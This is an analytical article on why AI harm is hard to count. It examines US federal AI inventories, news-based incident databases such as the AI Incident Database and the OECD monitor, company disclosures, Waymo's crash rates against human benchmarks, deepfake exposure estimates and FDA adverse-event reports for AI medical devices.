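An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard if the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The use keeps its high-impact label, so the share of high-impact uses stays the same even if the system becomes more dangerous. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use, so this has mattered little so far. One waiver covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had not classed as high-impact.

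### One entry, any number of decisions

The inventories don't record how much agencies use each system, which is the largest obstacle to using them as evidence about harm. OMB's reporting fields cover a system's purpose, vendor, data and stage of development. For high-impact uses already in operation, they also cover testing, monitoring and appeals. They don't cover how many decisions the system contributes to, how many people those decisions affect or how many harms the agency knows of.

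Without usage volumes, nobody can tell whether the 12.3% figure overstates or understates the high-impact share of actual use. If an agency has nine low-impact tools that each run 1,000 times a year and one high-impact tool that runs a million times, high-impact AI makes up 10% of the entries but 99% of the runs. The figure could also be an overstatement if low-impact tools such as office chatbots are used heavily. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. If 10,000 people each ask five questions per working day, one entry for an office chatbot represents about 12 million exchanges a year.

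### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked an early round of inventories in a December 2023 report. GAO found that 20 agencies had reported 1,241 uses, but only five had given complete information on every use. Nine agencies had wrongly included 277 research uses, more than a fifth of all entries. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI, and four agencies had listed some uses twice. Agencies had not cleared another 353 uses for publication, including all 117 at the Department of Energy.

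NASA was one of the nine agencies. Its total was 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, 18 in the 2024 inventory and 425 in the 2025 one. The changes seem to come mostly from how NASA treated research.

These errors mostly made the inventories too long. GAO's figures don't show how many uses agencies had failed to list. Counting those would require comparing the inventories with an independent record, such as contracts or software licences. More recent cases suggest that omissions and delays occur. Homeland Security's July 2026 update gave June 2025 as the start date for a high-impact translation tool used in immigration interviews, but the previous version had listed the tool as in development. The department also deleted, without explanation, the entry for an assistant that had helped airport-security staff answer the public's questions since December 2024. According to Brookings, the inventories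 also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

Brookings found that the inventory lacked some of the required details about how agencies managed risks for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. Some agencies have since added the missing details, including Veterans Affairs, which did so for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

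The Netherlands also publishes risk categories in its public algorithm register, which separates high-risk AI systems, other "impactful" algorithms, and all remaining algorithms. But the register includes algorithms that follow fixed rules written by people, which the American definition of AI excludes. The shares in the two countries would therefore not be comparable even if both lists were complete.

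### A list to sample from

A complete register would still help researchers measure harm, because they could draw a random sample from it. Collections of news reports contain only the systems that someone complained about or a journalist noticed. From a register of 3,000 deployed uses, an auditor could pick 300 at random and investigate them whether or not anyone had complained. If a thorough investigation found no harm in any of the 300 over a year, the auditor could estimate, using the rule of three, that no more than about 1% of all uses did harm. Since high-impact uses are few, the auditor might examine all of them and sample only the rest.

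That result would still be a share of use cases, but agencies may already hold part of the information needed for a base rate per decision. Vought's memorandum requires them to offer people affected by high-impact AI a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but OMB asks only whether an appeal process exists. If OMB also asked how many decisions each system had contributed to and how many of those were reversed on appeal, the inventory would give a first estimate of how often these systems contribute to wrong decisions about people. The estimate would probably be too low, because many people who are wrongly refused a benefit never appeal.

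## The AI Incident Database and other collections built from news reports

Incident databases list alleged harms, which the federal inventory omits, but they don't record how much people used the systems involved. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the researcher Sean McGregor started in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that the database was modeled on aviation, which became safer because the industry recorded and studied its accidents. According to the AIID, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no general measure of use equivalent to the passenger mile, so the AIID can supply only the numerator of a base rate of harm, and its count is incomplete.

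### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report through a web form. Most submissions are news articles, and a few are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in something they happened to read rather than searching systematically.

An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions:

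1. Was there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the system help cause the harm, so that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it?
4. Was there actual harm or a credible near miss?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

A report of a danger without an event, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, becomes an "issue" and stays out of the incident count.

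In the guide's examples, an invented legal citation is an incident if a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if someone catches it in a draft. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near miss, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Under these rules, most of the errors that the California physicians found in draft clinic notes would never enter the database. However, a harm only has to be alleged to count as an incident. The editors summarise what the sources claim and do not investigate whether it is true.

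The editor also has to decide whether the event is already in the database. A second article, a lawsuit or a recall about the same event becomes another report under the existing incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, added a category called "variants" for separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors can file a variant under the original incident, or create a new incident if merging the two would hide something important, so the total number of incidents depends partly on editorial judgement.

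Finally, the editor labels the incident with a date, the alleged developer and deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. Two research groups have added more detailed labels by hand, but by 2024 each had covered less than a third of the incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker instead uses a language model to classify every incident by type and rate its severity across ten categories of harm. MIT reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It still describes the resulting trends as only indicative, because the incidents are a biased sample however well they are labeled.

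### Automated and broader collections

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software rather than volunteers. According to the OECD, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

This process finds far more events than volunteers do, but it counts some of them more than once. The software uses a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week after the first reports can create a second entry. It also includes composite stories, which describe a pattern or collect several cases.

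Mengesha and colleagues saw the effect in their study of chatbots and self-harm. The monitor had 77 matching entries for the United States in 2025, but only three cases with four harms remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. Of the AIID's 12 matching entries for that year, six were individual cases. The two searches used slightly different criteria, but the monitor clearly did not contain six times as many cases as the AIID, despite having about six times as many entries.

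A third collection, AIAAIC, is also compiled by human editors, mostly from news reports, like the AIID. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", which indicates a broader scope.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, which had about 17,600 entries at the time. They used language models to remove OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and then grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 were in the AIID or AIAAIC and 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor.

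The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, so it held less than a fifth of the incidents that at least one of the three collections had recorded. Counting harms that none of them recorded would lower that share further.

### Why growth in entries is not growth in risk

The AIID had slightly more than 400 incidents in December 2022 and 962 in March 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incidents for August to October 2025. Atherton's next roundup lists 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148 for May to July 2026. The incident numbering implies another 109 for February to April 2026.

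These figures count incidents by the date editors created the entries, not the date of the events, so the jump from 109 to 148 in one quarter may not reflect a sharp rise in harm. Atherton notes that some incidents in a batch had surfaced late or had waited a long time for processing. Editors will also add more incidents in a quarter when they have more time, even if nothing else changes.

The OECD monitor grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 around 10 November. That increase of some 1,300 entries is almost as many as the AIID had collected since its launch. Both collections cover AI incidents worldwide, so the difference comes from how they gather and count reports. The OECD page *Event Registry data* shows that the monitor used a different method before November 2024, so a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change.

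The OECD says on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share does not show that AI has become safer, because AI news also includes product launches, investments and elections. A surge in coverage of any of these would lower the share of incidents even if AI did just as much harm.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

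Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Each number below is the chance of passing one filter after passing all the earlier ones, so the product for each harm is its inclusion probability. The example uses invented numbers for two harms that each occur 1,000 times.

| Filter | What has to happen | Robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Credit model wrongly rejects an applicant |
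|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1.0 | 0.5 |
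| **Inclusion probability** | **All six** | **0.2** | **0.002** |
| **Entries from 1,000 harms** | | **200** | **2** |

The two harms are equally common, but one has a hundred times as many entries as the other because the gaps between them at successive filters multiply. The largest gap is fivefold, at disclosure, and the database's volunteers are equally likely to pick up a published report of either harm.

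A change at a single filter can also create a false trend. If newspapers began to investigate credit scoring and the chance of disclosure rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of entries would rise from two to ten with no increase in wrong rejections.

Dividing the number of harms in the database by the probability that a harm is included would give an estimate of the true number, but for most uses of AI nobody knows that probability. Self-driving cars are an exception, because researchers can check the database against official crash records. Statisticians also have ways to estimate how many injuries from drugs and medical devices go unreported.

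### What companies disclose

Companies are often the first to know about a failure, so when they stay silent it is far less likely to become public. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but after eight years they mostly have not. He attributes this to legal risk, because a company that documents how its product hurt someone creates a record that the victim's lawyers can demand in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Governments could collect the data instead, but powerful companies have reason to resist a public record that increases their liability.

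Two studies support the view that companies rarely volunteer such information. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents that the AIID held in March 2025 and their 4,743 attached reports. Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a report with this tag.

Even that figure overstates how often companies acknowledged an incident. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many described reactions from victims, parents or politicians. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist's question, often by blaming a supplier or the user. Only five reports contained an official acknowledgement that the company had offered unprompted. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot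 that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. These reports cover at most five incidents, or about 0.5% of the total. The true share may be higher, since companies may have made statements that nobody submitted.

Allmendinger and colleagues looked for risk disclosures in companies' public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had ever disclosed that type of risk.

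In half of the cases (950), the company had not disclosed the relevant risk. Companies had disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

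The matching was generous, because a general warning that AI might make mistakes could count as disclosure. Companies reported the incidents themselves much less often, in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). They have become more willing to name risks, and the share of incidents whose risk type they never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But these warnings do not add to the count of actual incidents. The filings are also written for investors, so they are least likely to mention harms that cost the company nothing.

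### Which harms the collections miss

Richards and colleagues point out that the AIID draws almost entirely on English-language media. A wrong decision by a welfare agency in Indonesia is therefore much less likely to become an entry than the same decision in Ohio. A few prolific submitters also influence which incidents are included. The database had seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police technology may come from a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

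Large companies also appear in many of the entries. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents involved at least one of 16 big technology firms. Among the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, five companies accounted for 76%. The same companies also have a large share of the world's users, so these figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

Sudden and shocking harms are more likely to be reported than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly could have been. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers independently gave each incident one code for harm to individuals, one for harm to society and one for the main failure, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

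Sexualised depictions of children (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) together made up a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, or 6%. The codebook's category for desensitisation contained none. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how common the harms are. When pupils circulate fake nude images of a classmate, there is a victim, a date and often a police investigation, whereas a child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any event that a journalist could report. The study cannot measure how many such cases are missing, but there are probably more than a few.

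The AIID's rules also favour harms to identifiable people over harms spread across a population. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident if the source identifies no particular events. A study finding that a hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of women may add nothing to the incident count if it names none of them, while a single rejected applicant who sues can add one incident. The rule is sensible for an archive of events, but the incident count can therefore leave out some of the most widespread harms.

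Coverage may also fade as a harm becomes familiar. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes. Some took up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. This is weaker evidence than there is for the other biases, because a theme can also decline when the harm becomes rarer or other themes grow faster. But Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that make an incident more likely to enter a database. They also note that some harms, such as sexual deepfakes, have become too common to track through individual reports, and recommend using surveys and data from the platforms for those.

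### How many people one entry covers

Even a complete database would not give a count of harms, because one entry can describe a single death and another can describe many harms. Besides the six individual cases, the AIID's entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 included three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described, for a total of between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two of the composite accounts. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

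Entries differ in size because each one follows the event or story that its source describes, and sources describe events at different scales. The AIID's editors have struggled with this for years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) reviews the problems met in cataloguing more than 750 incidents. A main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families were ruined financially, and many children went into foster care. The AIID records all of this as one incident, but an editor could also justify recording a separate incident for each family.

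The scandal is also hard to date, because it is uncertain when the algorithm entered the decision process and the harm continued after the accusations ended. An annual count must assign the incident to a single year, and the choice of year is somewhat arbitrary.

Repeated failures are also undercounted, since no team of editors could write up every case in which a popular chatbot fails its users in the same way. Overcounting is possible too, because Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a coordinated campaign and another for a notable event within it, such as a particular deepfake in a disinformation operation. Both entries are useful to someone looking for examples, but anyone who adds them up counts part of the harm twice.

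Paeth and colleagues also found harms to society especially hard to compare with other harms. In one incident, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear whether any individual viewer was harmed, or how to count the damage to public debate.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report every incident, because logs may be incomplete or lost, and no record shows whether the harm would have happened without AI. Paeth and colleagues still support collecting reports, since people in aviation and cybersecurity have learned from incidents despite similar uncertainty.

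### What a single case can prove

Most of these problems disappear when the question is whether a kind of harm happens at all, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it does, even in a biased sample. The AIID includes the case of a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. If the reports are accurate, chatbots that answer questions for an organisation can endanger people. The case does not contradict the Bundesnetzagentur, which lists customer service chatbots among uses without particular risks, because the regulator's claim is about the vast majority of applications.

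The absence of a record does not show that no harm occurred, because any of the six filters can keep a harm from being recorded. Atherton and McGregor give researchers the same warning about sectors and countries with no records.

Individual cases can also show how a harm happens. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Jiao and colleagues regard the detector's mistake as ordinary. The harm was severe because the school's procedure did not require a person to confirm the alarm before police responded. A laboratory test could have measured the detector's error rate without revealing this danger.

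Jiao and colleagues traced 779 of their 1,331 incidents mainly to how people or organisations had deployed, designed or governed a system, and 196 to the model's technical behaviour. The coders agreed only moderately on these causes, so the exact split is uncertain. News reports also tend to lack the technical detail needed to explain a failure. Richards and colleagues cite one exception, an analysis of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, which identified 24 sources of risk. That analysis could draw on official investigations, which most incidents in the database never receive.

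A carefully cleaned count can also give a minimum rate of harm when researchers have an estimate of exposure. The OECD monitor's cleaned entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 contained four harms, and Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were roughly 12 million relevant conversations that year. If chatbots contributed to all four harms, the rate was at least 1 in 3 million conversations. This minimum doesn't show that such harm is rare, because the monitor may have missed most cases. If only one harm in 500 reached the monitor, as in the invented example of the credit model, the true rate would be about 1 in 6,000.

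## Self-driving cars, where harms and miles are both counted

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States must report collisions to regulators, so researchers can check how many a news-based database misses. California also requires these companies to report miles driven. For at least one company, researchers can therefore calculate a base rate of harm and compare it with that of human drivers.

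### What companies must report

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report every crash with a death, an injury or any property damage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Companies had ten days to report a collision and reported their miles once a year. Under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, collision reports align with the federal ones, and companies must report mileage every month for cars in testing and every quarter for cars in regular service, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

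The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set the federal rules in its 2021 Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which need an attentive human. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 16, 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Failing to report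 can cost a company $27,874 a day.

The amendment abolished the one-day deadline for reports (the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025), and companies no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). Crashes with damage of $1,000 or less now have to be reported only if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. If a human driver scratches a stationary robotaxi, for example, the company usually no longer has to report it.

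The amendment makes trends across 2025 harder to interpret because it removed many minor crashes from the federal record halfway through the year. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that self-driving cars had about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, a fall of more than 40%. Miles driven rose 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents still nearly doubled. Some of the fall in the rate may come from the amendment.

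The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS reports that Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and that its competitors do not. Crash rates can therefore be calculated only for companies that choose to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their frequency, so it can include every company that files reports but can't estimate how often any of them crash.

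### Press reports against official collisions

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham, Taiye Chen and colleagues, used California's records to test the coverage of the news-based AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, compared with 793 official collision reports in the California records. Some of the 75 happened outside California, so the database included fewer than 75 of the 793 reported collisions, or less than one in ten.

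The AIID catches few collisions, and its monthly count also correlates only weakly with the official one. Abraham and colleagues compared the two over 85 months. (They date the period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the total must be wrong.) The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Since the press may take time to report a crash, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

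They then sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from how health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The phases from the two records matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

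The two records could not agree in 46 of the 85 months, because the AIID had no incident in those months and the official record was never assigned the corresponding phase. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. So the AIID matches the official record slightly better in months with incidents, but not well enough for a regulator to rely on.

The researchers also used an algorithm to find turning points, where the typical level of each series shifts. It found five in the official record and three in the AIID, but only two matched, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other official turning points were in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, and the AIID had none on those dates. The researchers link these three to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor.

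In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average for all self-driving cars was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though that difference could easily be chance. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in press coverage. Anyone relying on the news-based series could have concluded that the danger was growing just after one of the largest fleets had stopped operating.

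The researchers also had mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the AIID's monthly incident count stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. This fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), since a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant.

Over four years, that slope adds up to a drop of about 1.1 incidents per million miles, from an average of 1.67, which would be a large improvement if it were real. But the calculation rests on only 39 incidents. It also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California, so a crash in Arizona raises the rate even though miles driven there aren't counted. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the researchers' view that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents.

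Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models can't recover the level of risk from the AIID alone, but that experts who know the industry could. When Abraham's team read the entries, they picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016 and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023. This was an easy test, because they already knew the industry's history and had seen the official record. A fairer test would use a panel that didn't know the history and hadn't seen the record.

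### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's taxis without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes.

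Waymo's *Safety Impact* applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The company divides its crashes in the federal reports by its driverless miles. It calculates the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police.

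The table also includes *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The expected numbers are calculated from the published reductions. The 95% intervals account only for uncertainty in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
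|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash a person would report to police (IIHS) | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

Waymo's cars are involved in about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. The figures here include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, where injury crashes were 48% below the human level. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40% less often, so other people's driving probably accounts for many of the remaining crashes.

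Researchers can also compare the AI with human drivers to estimate how much harm it prevented. By Waymo's figures, it prevented about 841 injury crashes. This estimate assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every mile the AI drove, but some passengers would have taken a bus, and taxis drive empty between trips.

### Disputes over the comparison

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while Waymo must report even small ones. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, a vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look more dangerous than it is. The 32% correction for unreported injury crashes makes Waymo look safer, but it is a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without it, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

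Teoh and colleagues instead read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies. People often fail to report crashes that they should, so this method probably still understates Waymo's advantage. It also depends on judgement, and the researchers say reading every report will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

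The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the police there record fewer minor crashes than elsewhere, the human rate will look too low. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with injuries in San Francisco at 90% below the human rate.

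Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison partly answers the objection in Streetsblog USA's title that the average driver is a low bar. But the average still includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

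Safety comparisons depend heavily on the choice of roads. Waymo estimates the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles on the streets it uses in San Francisco and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. A company could make its cars look more than three times safer by driving them in Phoenix and comparing them with human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts for location to prevent this, but acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The results therefore can't establish how safe they would be on freeways or in snow.

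Waymo's researchers wrote the main studies, and the company profits from a good result. But it has published the identification numbers of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can check them against the federal record. The IIHS study is the best evidence that the result does not depend on who wrote the study, since it found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But IIHS also relied on Waymo for the mileage. If Waymo overstated its miles, all these rates would be too low. Under California's new reporting rules, a regulator at least receives mileage figures.

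### Too few miles to settle deaths

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries because deaths alone are too rare to compare usefully. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal events at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three or four fatal events in 271.3 million miles, and fewer than one in the 56.7 million miles of the peer-reviewed study.

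Even 271.3 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles (by the rule of three), which is the lower end of the human range. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, the difference would probably not be clear until its cars had driven about a billion miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes freeways and rural roads.

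The reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, since the same kinds of collisions tend to cause both. But this is an inference, and a rare software fault that causes one very severe crash every few hundred million miles could be missing from the record so far.

### Deepfakes, with GitHub stars in place of miles

No one counts deepfakes the way Waymo counts miles, but Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They estimated exposure from the GitHub stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months because tools go out of date. They also adjusted for public attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake". They then measured risk as the difference between the number of incidents recorded and the number their model predicted.

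This measure jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The researchers describe the harm as endemic and unmitigated. They still found a lasting rise when they varied several settings, and they take this as evidence that the signal is robust enough to help with a diagnosis.

The result held when the model changed in those tests, but every test used stars to measure exposure. If people moved from open-source tools to commercial apps, the number of deepfakes could multiply without any increase in stars. With self-driving cars, the researchers could check their results against official collision records, and they found that the results based on the AIID were badly wrong. No such record exists for deepfakes, so a similar error would go unnoticed.

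The details also depend on choices the researchers wouldn't have needed to make if they had counted actual use. When they reran the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, the break fell between September 2021 and February 2022, and the rise in risk after it ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 standard deviations above average. None of these numbers can be converted into harms per video or per user, so they can't be compared with the rate of harm for any other use of AI.

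The last eight months of the data, February to September 2025, are the hardest to interpret. The AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period, but stars had grown so quickly that the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average. A finer version of the analysis labels these months "rare mitigated", while the main version labels them "endemic unmitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less dangerous per use or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

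## Medical devices and drugs, where underreporting has been measured

Medical devices fall between self-driving cars and deepfakes in how much is reported about their harm and use. US law requires companies to report serious harm from devices, but nobody has to report how often doctors use them. Health care also has decades of research into how many harms go unreported, which most other fields lack.

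### How a report reaches the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports about devices in a public database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain events. For manufacturers, these are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report, but only five if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

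Health professionals and patients may report problems but don't have to (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*). Manufacturers can report only what they learn of, so even mandatory reporting depends on someone at the bedside noticing a problem, connecting it with the device and telling somebody. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists common reasons this fails: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in a culture where people don't report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about devices of all kinds. About 45% had encountered an adverse event, but only about 17% had ever reported one.

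Doctors can't detect some AI errors from a single case, so they have no event to report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong.

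### The reports on AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices. A BioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor (275) account for 63% of the reports. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 82%.) Babic and colleagues caution that these two products may not be worse than others, because their makers may report more diligently and MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device.

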